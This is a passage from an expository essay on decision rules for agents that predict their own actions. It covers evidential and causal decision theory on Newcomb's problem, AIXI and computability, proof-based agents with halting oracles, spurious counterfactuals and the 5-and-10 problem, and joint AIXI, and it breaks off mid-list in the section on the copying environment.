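# Agents that condition on their own actions: specification with oracles and computable approximations

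## The decision rule and the two obstacles to computing it

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. Philosophers mostly apply EDT to single choices. Researchers who study idealized artificial agents apply it to an agent that acts repeatedly, receives input from the world after each action, and has to learn what kind of world it is in. Because that world contains the agent, the agent needs beliefs about its own actions as well as everything else. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent is outside its environment and only has to predict the environment.

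The rule takes one line to write, but no computer can follow it exactly in full generality. Even proving that an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power could follow it takes some work.

### The rule, symbol by symbol

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action a and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r, a number for how well that step went. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far: a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives essentially this rule for the choice at step t:

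choose the action a that maximizes E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h, a ]

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The γ's are positive discount factors that make distant rewards count for less and shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. The vertical bar means "given", and the history and the action under consideration appear to its right. The agent calculates this expected value for every available action and takes the one with the highest value.

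Most of the difficulty comes from the probabilities that E depends on, which come from one distribution over whole sequences of actions and percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) splits such a distribution into a self-model, which gives the probability of the next action after a history, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next percept after a history and an action. Multiplying the probabilities from the two models, alternating between them at each step, gives the probability of any history.

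Because actions have probabilities, they also count as evidence. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the world with equal weight, and it would take action a with probability 0.9 if the first were true and 0.3 if the second were. Conditioning on a changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent then uses these new weights to forecast the percept.

The expectation also runs over later actions. In Wyeth's version, the one-step evidential rule, the agent chooses only its present action and predicts later ones with the same distribution it uses to predict everything else. Meulemans and colleagues instead have the agent plan a whole policy, which gives an action (or a probability for each action) after every history. The two versions can differ when an agent has reason to doubt that it will carry out its plans.

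The formula requires the joint probability of h and a to be positive, because that probability is the denominator of the conditional probability. The agent therefore cannot evaluate an action that it is certain not to take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that in a deterministic world, under a sufficiently accurate description, every action except the actual one has probability zero. The usual remedy is to require a distribution that gives every action positive probability.

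### Newcomb's problem

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the main rival of EDT, an agent should choose the action with the best expected causal effects and ignore what the choice reveals about things it does not affect. The two theories recommend the same action in most everyday decisions, but different actions in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

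Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat the contents of the opaque box as a hidden state s, either full or empty. Both theories average the payoff of an action over the two states, with different weights:

EDT: value of a = sum over s of P(s | a) × payoff of a in s

CDT: value of a = sum over s of P(s) × payoff of a in s

Suppose the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent considers its choice. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. An EDT agent therefore values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A CDT agent leaves the probability at 0.5 for both actions, since neither can change what is already in the box.

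| Action | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT agent would two-box whatever fixed probability it gave to the box being full, not just 0.5, because two-boxing always has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher. For the EDT agent, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is far below the 99% in the example. Philosophers have argued over which answer is right for more than 50 years, and according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, no consensus is in sight.

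Specifying an agent mathematically also requires different inputs under the two theories. An EDT agent needs only the joint distribution over actions and percepts, while a CDT agent also needs a causal model that specifies which facts were settled independently of the action. Everitt and colleagues show that redefining a problem's hidden states can change what a CDT agent does even if every probability of actions and percepts stays the same, but never changes what an EDT agent chooses. Conditional probabilities are also more practical to build on, according to Meulemans and colleagues, because current machine-learning models estimate them and do not easily support causal interventions.

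### The universal prior and AIXI

One can write the distribution for Newcomb's problem by hand, but an agent meant to work in any world needs a prior that covers every regularity it might encounter. The standard candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s.

The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when it is fed coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program contributes about one part in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one part in a million. Equivalently, the prior is a weighted mixture of all hypotheses that programs can express. Simple hypotheses, those with short programs, get most of the weight, and none gets zero.

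Any computable process that generates the data therefore has positive weight from the start. This condition is called a grain of truth, and it guarantees that the predictions converge quickly to the right probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a bound on the total number of errors. If a predictor that knew the true process would make E errors, one that uses the universal prior makes at most E plus a term on the order of the square root of E.

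Marcus Hutter combined this theory of prediction with planning in 2000 and named the agent AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. AIXI weights all of them by a universal prior and searches through its possible futures, taking the maximum over its own actions and the average over percepts.

AIXI departs from the evidential rule by treating its actions as inputs to the environment. Leike and Hutter note that an environment is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". It gives the probability of percepts for each sequence of actions but assigns no probability to the actions. Actions by themselves therefore cannot change the weight of an environment, as percepts can. Demski and Garrabrant, in their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees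 the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game.

Wyeth gives an example, credited to Samuel Alexander, in which this arrangement fails. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. Because AIXI plans its actions and never predicts them, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent with a self-model could learn from its own history that it tends to misbehave there.

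An obvious repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence, including actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the resulting agent and calls it joint AIXI. How well the repair works depends on how hard these objects are to compute.

### Levels of computability

"Uncomputable" covers a range of cases, some much worse than others. Three levels matter here.

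| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The answer, or any requested number of its digits, and then it stops | Whether a given whole number is prime |
| Lower semicomputable | Estimates that never fall and that converge to the answer | The value that is 1 if a given program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Guess 0, run the program, and change the guess to 1 if it halts |
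| Limit computable | Estimates that may rise and fall but converge to the answer, with no known bound on when they get close | The value that is 1 if exactly one of two given programs halts. Guess 0, change to 1 when one program halts, and change back to 0 if the other halts too |

In the lower semicomputable example, a guess of 1 is final, but a guess of 0 might still change. In the limit computable example, the guess changes at most twice, but an observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it will change again.

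A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts, which no program can do in general. For example, a program could check the odd numbers in order and stop when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The search may run forever, but a halting oracle would immediately determine whether it ends, and so whether such a number exists. A program with a halting oracle can compute exactly what is limit computable. The oracle works only for ordinary programs. Determining whether programs that use a halting oracle halt requires a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle require an even stronger one, and so on. Logicians call this sequence the arithmetical hierarchy.

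### A fully general prior is uncomputable

The universal prior is lower semicomputable. We can approximate the probability of a sequence x from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever another n-bit program prints an output that begins with x. The total never falls, but we can't tell how much further it will rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x later.

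The decision rule needs conditional probabilities, each of which is a ratio of two such totals. As both totals rise, the ratio can rise or fall, so the conditional version of the universal prior is only limit computable. Leike and Hutter's companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), gives this result and the computability levels of several variants of the prior.

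Planning is even harder to compute than the prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable, so no program can approximate it, however long it runs. They identify two obstacles. The first is ties between actions. Either action will do when two have equal value, but the agent has to determine whether the values are equal, and it can't do that from estimates that only keep getting closer together. The second is that the usual definition of value conditions on the interaction continuing forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and that uses a different definition of value, is limit computable. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal of this kind, arguing that an ideal nothing can approximate would be no guide to practical research.

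No computable prior is general enough to give positive weight to every computable process. Suppose a program predicts each next bit of a sequence by printing a fraction, its probability for a 1. A second program can run this predictor at every step and print a bit that received a probability of one half or less. The second program is computable, but the predictor gives the first n bits of its output a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. If a prior gave this sequence a fixed positive weight, the probability of those bits would never fall below that weight. The predictor therefore lacks a grain of truth for this computable process.

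### The self-prediction loop

A halting oracle would overcome the ideal agent's uncomputability, but the evidential rule has a second difficulty that the oracle does not remove. The agent's distribution has to predict the agent's actions, and the agent chooses those actions by consulting the distribution, so the prediction and the choice each depend on the other.

No program can correctly predict the output of every other program. Suppose P is meant to do this, and let D be a program that contains a copy of its own code and runs P on it. D prints 1 if P returns 0, and prints 0 if P returns 1. If P never returns an answer, D prints nothing and P has made no prediction. P therefore either predicts D's output incorrectly or fails to predict it at all. Replacing P with an oracle does not help if D can call the same oracle. A halting oracle avoids the contradiction only because the programs it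 is applied to cannot call it.

An ordinary reward-maximizer behaves exactly like D in some games. If a game pays one dollar whenever the agent's action differs from P's forecast, and the agent sees the forecast before acting, then the action with the highest expected reward is always the opposite of the forecast.

Other agents create a similar circularity. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players, each of whom keeps a list of policies the other might be following and plays the best response to that list. The first player's best response may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs, and the second player's new best response may then be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy changes the first player's beliefs in turn. A fixed point avoids this regress because it is a list that already contains the best responses that players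 with that list would compute.

The universal prior is not such a fixed point. Its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, so a world that contains a copy of AIXI lies outside AIXI's own set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI has the same defect. Its prior covers the joint sequence of actions and percepts, but the process that generates the sequence includes joint AIXI, which the prior does not cover. The prior therefore lacks a grain of truth, and the usual guarantee that predictions converge does not apply. Letting the hypotheses use a halting oracle does not close the gap, because exact planning over the richer set requires a still stronger oracle.

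Researchers have tried four main ways to make the rule well defined all the same:

- An agent can search for proofs of what follows from each action, with a halting oracle to say whether a proof exists.
- An agent can condition a universal prior on its own actions and use a halting oracle to compute the conditional probabilities.
- A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may call the same oracle, and it avoids contradiction in cases like D by randomizing.
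- A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, among them statements about the agent's own output, and improves them over time.

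## Proving what follows from each action with a halting oracle

The first approach replaces the probabilities in the decision rule with logical proofs. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that the action leads to a particular utility, then takes the action with the highest proven utility. The best-known version is in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). Slepnev credits the idea to himself and Vladimir Nesov. They wanted to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose a whole policy by the utility it expects if its own algorithm follows that policy. Their model simplifies this to choosing one action in a world without randomness.

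### The model

The world is a program U that outputs a utility, and the agent is a program A that runs inside U and outputs an action. Both can call a halting oracle. A has the source code of U and of itself, which is possible because a program can be written to reproduce its own text.

A reasons in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs by coding them as numbers. A uses the oracle only to check whether S proves a given statement. To do this, A describes a program that searches the proofs in S one by one and halts if it finds a proof of the statement, then asks the oracle whether that program halts. The search program makes no oracle calls, so a halting oracle can answer the question even when the statement is about A itself.

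A then follows three steps:

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, take that action immediately.
2. For every action a, find a utility u for which S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

In step 1, if S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had worked out the rule earlier in 2011, for agents without an oracle, as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent never acts in step 1. The rule still ensures that S contains no proof that the agent will avoid an action.

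In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to get the agent's choice, so the prediction is always right. Let action 1 be one-boxing and action 2 be two-boxing. Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that the agent one-boxes.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Both follow from the code of U, without any analysis of how A works.

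**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". U cannot output both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove A()≠1. Step 1 would then make A output 1, so S would have proved something false, which is impossible because S is sound. The same argument applies to action 2.

A therefore finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

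The argument needs soundness only in Lemma 2. Slepnev originally wrote that S would be inconsistent, meaning that it would prove a contradiction, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Consistency is enough for the first action that step 1 checks. If S proves A()≠a for that action, then S can also prove that this proof exists, and hence that A outputs a, which contradicts A()≠a. For the next action on the list, Slepnev and a commenter needed the stronger assumption that S together with the axiom "S is consistent" is consistent.

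S cannot prove Lemma 2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if S proved that it does not prove some statement, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. We can still prove the lemma in a stronger system, such as the usual axioms of set theory.

S cannot prove A()=1 either, although A does output 1. Such a proof would yield A()≠2, and step 1 would then make A output 2. If A were an ordinary program that halts, S could prove its output by tracing the computation. The oracle calls prevent this, so S cannot prove what A will output even though A is deterministic.

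### Spurious counterfactuals

Step 2 uses "A()=a implies U()=u" to stand for "if the agent took action a, it would get u". The two differ when the agent does not take a, because an implication with a false first half is true in logic, so "A()=a implies U()=u" holds for every u. An implication that holds only because the agent does not take a is a spurious counterfactual.

The standard illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent's utility is the value of the bill it takes, and it has the source code of the world, so the choice should be trivial. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how an agent that lacks step 1 can still take the $5. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then PA proves X. Here X is "the agent takes the $5":

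1. PA proves "taking $5 yields $5" from the code of the world, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose that X is provable. Then "the agent does not take $10" is also provable, and so is "taking $10 yields $0", because its first half is provably false.
3. Suppose the agent comes across the proof of "taking $10 yields $0" before any proof that gives the $10 bill another value. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, so X is true.
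4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent really does take the $5.

All of the agent's beliefs are true. It believes that if it takes the $10, it gets $0, and this implication is true because the agent takes the $5. The argument depends on the order in which the agent searches, and PA must be able to prove what that order is. Otherwise, one could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

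Step 1 breaks the argument at stage 3. If "the agent does not take $10" were provable, the agent would take the $10 before comparing any utilities. So PA can no longer prove that the agent would take the $5 if X were provable.

According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the problem. Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) then constructed an agent that has this problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that the action is best. The search program ignores every proof except one that taking $5 is best. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes the $5. The statement "taking $5 yields $5, and not taking it yields at most $5" is then true because the agent took the $5. Löb's theorem again guarantees that the proof exists. A program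 can therefore lead an agent that accepts any valid proof to a bad action by selecting which valid proofs the agent receives.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) compares three agent designs. A satisficer takes an action once it proves that the action reaches some fixed level of utility. It avoids the 5-and-10 problem because it relies only on an implication about the action it takes, so the implication's antecedent is true. A maximizer must also evaluate the actions it rejects, which is where spurious counterfactuals arise. A "meliorizer" has a default action and switches only if it proves that another action is better. If its default is to take the $10 bill, it may prove "taking $10 yields $1" and switch to the $5, which makes the statement vacuously true. Realistic agents that only try to improve on a default therefore face the problem too.

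Benson-Tilsen also asks whether a cleverer search order could replace step 1. In this model, the agent has an oracle for provability and tests the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order, recording the first one it can prove. The recorded value is always either the true utility or the first value on the list. If PA proves a wrong value for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every value for that action, so the agent records the first one on the list.

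Under Benson-Tilsen's theorem, an agent that tests $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill takes the $5, while an agent that tests $10 first for both bills takes the $10. In general, an order guarantees the best action, whatever the true utilities are, if and only if it starts every action's tests with the highest possible utility or with a placeholder higher than any real utility. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent avoids an action, the agent would record the placeholder for that action and take it, contradicting the proof.

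Soares and Fallenstein use the same idea without a separate first step. Their algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the current one. If PA proved that the agent does not follow some policy, that policy would provably lead to the best outcome, and the algorithm would return a policy that it provably does not return.

### Proofs compared with conditional probabilities

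An evidential agent calculates the utility it expects given that it takes action a, whereas the proof-based agent looks for the utility that provably follows from the statement that it takes a. If S proves that taking a leads to utility u, and the evidential agent gives action a positive probability, then its conditional probability of u given a is 1, and both agents arrive at u. They differ when S proves that the agent does not take a. Every utility then provably follows from the statement that it does, so the proof-based agent cannot single one out. The evidential agent's expected utility is undefined, because it cannot condition on an action of probability zero.

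Step 1 helps with both problems. Suppose an evidential agent assigns probabilities to logical statements, with probability 1 for everything S proves. If the agent plays chicken and S is sound, S has no proof of A()≠a. The conditional expectation is then well defined if the prior gives positive probability to every statement consistent with S. One could also design the agent to take any action whose probability is zero. But Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for logical probabilities, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this might only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal (smaller than every ordinary positive number).

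Evidential agents can handle uncertainty that the proof rule cannot. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent cannot prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. One can write U to return the average payoff, but must then work out the relevant probabilities in advance. However, giving every action a positive probability does not fully protect an evidential agent from the $5 and $10 problem, because it can learn mistaken expectations about an action it rarely takes.

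Readers suggested to Slepnev a seemingly simpler way to keep every action possible, which is to add a little randomness to the agent. He objected that this fails when the world contains several copies of the agent. Suppose that A normally two-boxes, but each call to A has an independent probability p of returning a coin flip instead. If the call that makes the choice returns one-boxing, the call that makes the prediction returns one-boxing with probability only p/2. The expected payoff is then p/2 × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, the same difference that a CDT agent would find. Sharing the random numbers between both calls restores the correlation, but the programmer must then identify every copy of the agent in the world.

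The proof-based agent A still one-boxes if someone rewrites U so that the calls to A are hard to recognize, as long as S can prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one. A also cooperates with an identical copy of itself in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. S can prove that the two copies act alike, and therefore that cooperating yields the higher payoff.

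### Objections and replies

Slepnev's optimality claim applies only when S proves that some action is best, in which case the agent takes that action. In many worlds S can't prove this. When one action has no provable utility, the original algorithm gives up, even if the agent can prove that another action is excellent. A commenter proposed counting unprovable utilities as zero. Slepnev agreed that the modified agent would work, but was reluctant to call it optimal in such worlds.

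Unprovable utilities are common in games between different agents. To evaluate its own action, A has to prove how the other player responds, and the other player may be searching for proofs about A. S often cannot settle whether that search fails, because a proof of failure would establish S's own consistency. Slepnev wrote that games between different algorithms seemed moderately difficult, and that games with different payoffs seemed very difficult, with "no foothold at all". Slepnev also argued that even against a simple opponent, which cooperates if and only if A does, A would find no complete set of proofs and give up, but withdrew the argument after a commenter found an error.

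An agent that finds every proof can also do poorly in asymmetric games. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, originally from Slepnev, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human cannot simulate the agent but knows that it is a powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best response, so it gets $1 while the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

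Other objections concern step 1. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the step. The theorem about search orders partly answers these objections by showing that agents of this type cannot guarantee the best action any other way. Benson-Tilsen takes it as a small piece of evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit what it knows about itself.

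*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can get around step 1. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and no other. Brain scans might let us prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving what it will choose. If we then assume that it chooses 10, it must picture a 10 and not a 5, which is a contradiction, so anything follows from the assumption. A predictor whose forecast we can work out in advance creates the same problem.

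This objection does not apply to the oracle version, because deriving a contradiction from "the agent chooses 10" proves that the agent does not choose 10, and the oracle detects every such proof, however indirect. The objection does apply to an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious counterfactual without finding the proof that would trigger step 1.

The same post also calls step 1 a hack, because it avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals in general. An example from Soares and Fallenstein supports this complaint. Suppose the outputs Low, Med and High are worth 1, 2 and 3, and we use proof search to ask what a program that always outputs Low should have done. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3", and the method may recommend Med. Playing chicken protects an agent only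 when it evaluates its own choice, and gives no general account of what would have happened if another program had acted differently.

### Limiting the length of proofs

One of the model's developers recalled in a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* that the first versions were ordinary algorithms with time limits, and that the oracle was added later, mainly to remove the arbitrary limit.

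A version without an oracle searches all proofs up to a maximum length L and takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. This agent always halts, so S can prove which action it takes by tracing its computation. S can therefore also prove spurious counterfactuals about every action the agent rejects. The agent is safe from these only if their proofs are longer than L.

Playing chicken can partly enforce this. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about utilities up to length L, and for proofs of A()≠a up to slightly more than 2L. If some action a had both a genuine and a spurious proof shorter than L, the agent could join the two into a proof of A()≠a within the longer limit. It would then take a, and S could verify this by tracing the computation, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, no action has both a genuine and a spurious proof shorter than L.

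The remaining difficulty is choosing L. Slepnev objects that the limit is a "magic constant" in the agent's code, which one cannot derive from the world program alone. If L is too small, the agent misses the genuine proofs. Removing the limit without adding an oracle doesn't help, because an agent that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a spurious one and then make its conclusion true by acting on it.

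Slepnev's 2012 post shows that genuine proofs aren't reliably shorter than spurious ones. Suppose the world program runs a long, irrelevant computation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that the agent gets $10 must account for that computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof that favors the $5 doesn't need to, so it stays about the same length. An agent that begins with actions likely to have short proofs could therefore be misled even without a malicious search program.

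*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where proof length fails altogether. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not, and action 2 always pays $5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields $10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively pay $10. Yet PA has a short proof that it yields $0:

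- If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 yields $10.
- PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and receives $10.
- The agent receives $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency.
- Only an inconsistent PA could do that, and if PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays $0.

PA does not prove that action 1 yields $10, so the agent takes action 2 and gets $5. Choosing the shorter proof would make an agent rely on the wrong one.

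### The version in provability logic

When there are finitely many actions and outcomes, a calculation in provability logic can replace the oracle. Provability logic adds an operator □ to ordinary logic, where □X means "PA proves X". One set of formulas describes the decision problem by giving the outcome for each action, and another describes the agent by giving its action. The agent's formulas may refer to actions and outcomes only inside a □, so the agent can only reason about the world, although the world can run the agent. This restriction guarantees that the circular definitions of agent and world have a solution.

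The usual agent in this setting, modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the current one, as in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm. It needs no explicit chicken step.

To find out what the agent does, we evaluate the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "provable" means "true at every lower level". Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there. The answers eventually stop changing, and the final one is what the agent does.

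In this example, an agent faces the $5 and $10 problem and tests the $5 bill before the $10 bill for each outcome. At level 0, "taking $5 yields $10" counts as provable, so the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. At level 1, that statement is no longer provable, because it was false at level 0. "Taking $10 yields $10" is provable, because the agent did not take the $10 at level 0, so the agent takes the $10. Nothing changes at higher levels.

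The table compares this with a variant in which the $10 bill is worthless if PA proves that the agent will not take it.

| Level | Ordinary problem | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the $5 bill, gets $5 | Takes the $5 bill, gets $5 |
| 1 | Takes the $10 bill, gets $10 | Takes the $10 bill, gets $0 |
| 2 and above | Takes the $10 bill, gets $10 | Takes the $5 bill, gets $5 |

In the variant, PA does not prove that the agent will refuse the $10 bill, so the bill is worth $10 and the agent should take it. But the agent takes the bill only at level 1, where the bill is worthless, so it concludes that taking it yields $0. The low levels represent situations that PA cannot rule out, in which PA proves false statements. The agent learns what an unchosen action would lead to only from those situations, which can differ from the real world in ways that affect the payoff.

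A stronger formal system solves some of these problems. If the payoff provably depends only on the agent's action, modal UDT chooses optimally once its formal system is strong enough. In the example where action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is consistent" lets the agent prove that action 1 yields $10. This result doesn't cover the variant in the table, because the payoff there also depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

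A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length extends some of these results to agents that an ordinary computer could run in principle. But the calculation by levels requires a finite list of outcomes. If the agent is uncertain which of infinitely many programs describes its world, the expected utilities no longer form a finite list, and the agent again needs an oracle or a limit on its search.

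## Conditioning a universal prior on one's own actions with a halting oracle

Proof search fails when an agent cannot prove what its actions lead to. An agent with a prior can still assign probabilities to the possible results. The most direct way to do this is to put the universal prior on the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then condition on the history and the action under consideration. If P(x) is the prior probability that the sequence begins with x, the probability of percept e after history h and action a is

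P(e | h, a) = P(hae) / P(ha)

Conditioning on the action *a* shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it. Wyeth and Hutter show that this would not happen if the prior treated the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The policy's probabilities would then cancel out of the ratio, leaving essentially AIXI's forecasts. But in the universal prior, a single program can generate both the actions and the percepts. A world that contains several similar agents also has a shorter description than one whose agents have nothing in common, because a program can reuse code for them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior of this kind always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

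### What the oracle provides

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discount factors have a finite sum. An agent with a halting oracle can then find an action within any margin ε of the best in four steps:

1. Find the probabilities. To test whether P(x) exceeds a fraction q, the agent writes a program that approximates P(x) from below and halts once the estimate passes q. The oracle determines whether this program halts. By starting with q = 1/2 and halving the remaining interval each time, the agent can locate P(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ in n questions.
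2. Find the ratios. P(ha) is positive, because some program prints any given finite sequence, so the agent can find a positive lower bound d for it. If the agent knows P(hae) and P(ha) to within δ, the error in their ratio is at most about 2δ/d. For example, if P(ha) is at least 0.001, knowing both probabilities to within 0.000005 gives the ratio to within 0.01.
3. Find the expected values. The agent ignores rewards so distant that they cannot matter. If a reward k steps ahead has a discount factor of 0.9ᵏ, all rewards from 66 steps ahead onward add up to less than 0.01. Only finitely many continuations remain, so the expected value is a finite sum.
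4. Choose. The agent calculates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its true value is at most ε below the best.

The program in step 1 makes no oracle calls, so an ordinary halting oracle is enough even though the agent used the oracle to choose some of the actions in x. In step 3, averaging over the agent's later actions gives the one-step evidential rule, and maximizing over them gives an agent that plans. Leike and Hutter prove the corresponding result for AIXI and show that ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

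Step 3 also depends on how the agent treats sequences that end. Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. According to Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the prior includes such programs because no procedure can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. Solomonoff's theory therefore uses a larger class that a procedure can list, and some hypotheses in this class lose probability as the sequence grows.

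The agent should count any rewards it receives before the sequence ends. The usual definition of AIXI's value counts only futures that continue forever, which can lead to strange choices. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and the world continues forever without further reward. AIXI chooses the second action. The usual definition would also undermine step 3, because a future could end at any later time, so the agent could not stop its calculation at a finite horizon.

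### Why exact ties remain a problem

Even with a halting oracle, the agent still needs the margin ε, because increasingly precise estimates never show that two values are exactly equal. The search for a difference also calls the halting oracle, so the same oracle cannot determine whether the search will end.

Leike and Hutter use ties to show how hard exact optimality can be. In one of their environments, the first action never gives a reward, and the second gives one only if a certain mathematical statement is true. An agent that breaks ties in favor of the first action takes the second exactly when the statement is true. One could therefore use its choices to answer questions that a halting oracle cannot. An agent with a margin of ε avoids this, because it may take either action when the possible gain is less than ε.

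### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

The oracle lets the agent apply the rule but does not guarantee that its forecasts are accurate. The usual guarantee requires a grain of truth, which may not hold here because the agent chooses its actions with a halting oracle that its hypotheses cannot use. The agent might still forecast percepts accurately, even if no hypothesis describes how it chooses its actions.

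Wyeth and Hutter studied this question because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an agent inside its world. Their joint AIXI uses the forecasts P(e | h, a) and plans its later actions, but it does not treat those actions as evidence before taking them. Because it is hard to guarantee anything about how the agent will act, they ask whether it still learns to predict its percepts in the worst case, where an adversary chooses its actions.

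In the very simple test environment, the agent takes action 0 or 1, and its only percept is a reward equal to that action. If the actions are 1, 0, 0, 1, the history is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. A person would soon notice that each percept copies the action before it.

The universal prior can fail to learn this, as *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) had already shown in another setting. The paper was motivated by classification, where a program sees an image, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images. Whether the universal prior can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence had been open for six years.

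They construct a sequence on which it fails by exploiting the programs that stop printing:

1. Choose a number n and start with an empty string. Approximate the prior from below, and whenever the estimates show that continuing with some bit has probability above 2⁻ⁿ, append the other bit.
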